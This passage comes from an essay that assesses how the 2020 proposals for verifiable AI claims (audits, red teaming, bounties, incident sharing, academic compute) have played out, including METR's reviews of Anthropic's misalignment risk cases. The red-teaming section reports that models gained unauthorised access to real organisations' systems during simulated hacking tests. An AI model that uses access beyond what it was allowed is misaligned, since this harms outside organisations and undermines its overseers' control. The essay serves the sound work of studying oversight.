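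Both mentions are brief, but documentation matters more to the argument than their length suggests, because a document is an obvious place to put a checkable claim. For example, an auditor with the test data could recalculate the bank's 25% error rate for young borrowers instead of trusting whoever wrote the document.

Besides the five proposals below, the report recommends standards for audit trails, research into how models reach their outputs, machine learning tools that protect private data, security features in AI chips, and a detailed measurement of the computing power that a single project uses.

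### Third party audits

Developers have some good reasons to keep their records secret, which may contain trade secrets, personal data or information that criminals could use. But secrecy also lets them avoid scrutiny. An outside auditor could examine the records and tell the public whether a developer's claims are accurate, without publishing the records.

Brundage and colleagues describe four possible forms of audit:

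- an independent body audits developers, with government power behind it to police and punish them;
- government agencies do all the work between them;
- one or more private expert organisations do it;
- a company audits itself and publishes some of the results.

The last is the weakest, since the company still decides what to publish. Brundage and colleagues were less sure whether the company under audit, the industry's largest firms or taxpayers should pay. A company that pays its own auditor gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, though they point out that in financial accounting the auditor's need for a good reputation counteracts this. They also admit that nobody had yet established the best techniques for auditing AI.

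By 2026, something close to private expert auditing existed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot early that year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from AI agents that these companies used internally.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, sometimes critically. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic's next report, in August, set out its case on misalignment (models acting on aims that their developer didn't intend) as eight numbered claims, several with their own sub-claims. This is much the format that Brundage and colleagues had in mind.

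Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that case for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review, though it neither did so nor redacted anything. Even so, a veto right is a serious defect in an audit, because readers can't know about reviews that a company has stopped.

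Anthropic changed the terms that month, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions in certain categories. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

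In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on far more private data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An outsider reading only Anthropic's public report would have struggled to reach that conclusion.

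Barnes, METR's founder, co-wrote the 2020 report, but that personal connection doesn't show that the report led to the reviews. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditing was an old idea in other industries.

Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably end the arrangement. Illinois, however, will require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models from 2028, becoming the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

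### Red team exercises

A red team looks for flaws in a system by thinking and acting like an attacker. Companies had long used red teams in computer security, but in 2020 few AI developers had people with the right skills. Brundage and colleagues recommended that developers run red team exercises and share their methods. They also suggested a community of red team specialists from different organisations, which would let smaller firms use expertise they couldn't afford alone.

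The drawback is that competitors would have to risk exposing their secrets to each other's staff. Specialists trained in the same methods might also miss the same flaws, leaving everyone feeling safer than they should.

Anthropic now has a permanent Frontier Red Team, and developers also use outside firms to build tests of their models' hacking skills. Such tests can do damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Brundage and colleagues did not list this risk among those of red teaming, perhaps because a model in 2020 could not have done much with an internet connection.

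### Bias and safety bounties

Outsiders who notice a problem with an AI system often have no formal way to report it and no reward for doing so. Some complain on social media instead. Software companies pay "bug bounties" to people who find security holes, and Brundage and colleagues wanted AI developers to try the same for bias and safety problems.

A company would publish its rates, paying more for more serious problems, and set a timetable for telling the public what people had found. It might pay even for a problem it couldn't fix, because it could at least warn users in the documentation. Unlike the security holes reported through ordinary bug bounties, which a programmer can often repair in an afternoon, bias in a model may take new data and retraining to fix.

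Brundage and colleagues thought there might be too few bounty hunters to give much assurance, and that badly designed rewards could draw people into the wrong work. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

Companies have since tried both kinds. In 2021, Twitter ran a contest to find bias in the software that cropped users' photographs. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new ways to get round its models' safeguards across many topics (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, 2024). It is hard to say how common such programmes are in 2026, partly because companies can run them privately. Bounties for broken safeguards are probably easier to run than bounties for bias, since it is clearer when someone has earned the money.

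### Sharing AI incidents

A developer that publishes an account of its own failure suffers the embarrassment, while others get most of the benefit because they can avoid the same mistake. Brundage and colleagues proposed that a neutral body collect accounts of incidents under confidentiality agreements and remove the companies' names before sharing them. They admitted that this would not show whether a company had reported everything.

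The report's main example was the AI Incident Database, then a pilot project at the Partnership on AI. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, traces it to late 2018. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, had noticed that aviation keeps systematic records of its failures and that AI companies kept repeating each other's mistakes. The Partnership helped at first, and a separate nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, later took over the database.

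Yang did early work on the AI Incident Database while it was at Partnership on AI (PAI), but the database doesn't specify what that work was. In PAI's launch announcement, *When AI Systems Fail*, McGregor thanks people who had kept lists of incidents but does not mention Yang. Yang may have organised the project within PAI, which would fit Yang's job, but this is a guess.

The announcement also connects the database with Yang's main project, ABOUT ML, whose team planned to search the incidents for new questions to add to its documentation guidance. In one incident, translation software turned a user's "good morning" into "attack them", and the user was arrested. This case might prompt the question of how readers will know that a machine translated the text. Drawing questions from incidents is a good idea, but there is no sign of it in the pilots that PAI later ran.

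The database has grown a great deal. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, counted more than 5,000 reports and 400,000 users in 2025, and appealed for money to keep it going. Several reports can describe one incident, so the number of incidents is much smaller. Most of the material comes from the press and other public sources.

This limits what anyone can conclude from it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm, and explains that the database doesn't judge the truth of every allegation. Even counting incidents is difficult. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear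 when the harm began or ended, and an editor could record one incident or one for every family. The database is good for learning what can go wrong, but a rising total might only mean that journalists are paying more attention.

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build their own collections and share them, but concedes that this has not happened in the way the founders hoped. The reason is mainly legal. A company that writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone may have to give it to the injured person's lawyers, so the companies that understand the failures best have the most reason not to write them down.

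This is a problem for the 2020 proposal, which was designed mainly to protect companies' reputations. Removing a company's name from a shared report doesn't stop a court from demanding the original. McGregor now advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn these into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That could well make products safer, but outsiders would have nothing to check.

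Some companies do publish. Anthropic disclosed three of its four break-ins in July 2026 and the fourth in September. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic found it only when it collected records to share with METR and came across transcripts that its first search had missed. Raji and Yang had argued that writing documentation would make teams discover things about their own systems, and preparing records for an outsider seems to have had the same effect here.

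Laws are also starting to require incident reports. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California, where the law is already in force, and will have 72 hours in New York from January 2027. McGregor notes that California's rule covers only the most serious or safety-critical cases, and that the infrastructure to collect and distribute such reports at scale doesn't exist yet. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the terms and prepare for federal reporting. A reporting deadline presumably wouldn't have helped with Anthropic's fourth incident during the roughly seven months when the company didn't know about it.

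### Computing power for academics

Brundage and colleagues asked governments to spend substantially more on computing for universities, so that academics could check companies' claims about their AI systems. They classed this proposal as a hardware mechanism because access to chips makes such checks possible. Academics have less financial interest in the results than companies do, but they also have far less computing power. With more of it, they could rebuild a commercial model and test it thoroughly, run automated searches for its failures, or check how much computing a company needed to train it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that the money would have to come from other public spending.

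The American government has moved in this direction. Jamison (2026) reports in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* that the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will jointly run an operations centre for the National AI Research Resource, a public programme that gives researchers access to computing power and other tools. The National Science Foundation is also starting regional computing hubs. Bennet (2026) reports in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* that there will be ten in the first round.

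There is no evidence that the 2020 report prompted any of this, and it cites several people who had already called for such funding. The NSF presents the hubs as a way to speed up scientific discovery, not to check what companies say about their models. Some researchers may use them for that anyway, but $100 million split between ten hubs is $10 million each, far too little to rebuild a leading commercial model.

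### Why checkable claims are not enough

Brundage and colleagues end with three reasons why verifiable claims can't ensure responsible behaviour. The first is that narrow claims are easier to verify than the broad ones people care about most. A tester can check the claim about explosives with 300 prompts. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a company's models could cause a catastrophe, and even METR's reviewers could offer only a best guess.

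The second is that people may not check a claim even when they can. Customers often choose a product for its convenience or brand, and Brundage and colleagues think the burden of checking shouldn't fall on customers anyway. Compulsory audits would help, but the Illinois law covers only large developers of the most advanced models, so the bank with its loan model would not have to hire an auditor.

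The third is that proving a claim false may change nothing, because the people it harms often lack the power to force a correction. Few such people attended the 2019 workshop that began the project. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that it needed more people from low income communities, people with disabilities and people of colour.

They conclude that regulation is needed to fill this gap, but so far it has filled only part of it. METR can publish its disagreement with Anthropic but can't order the company to do anything. New York will be able to fine developers, but its law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.
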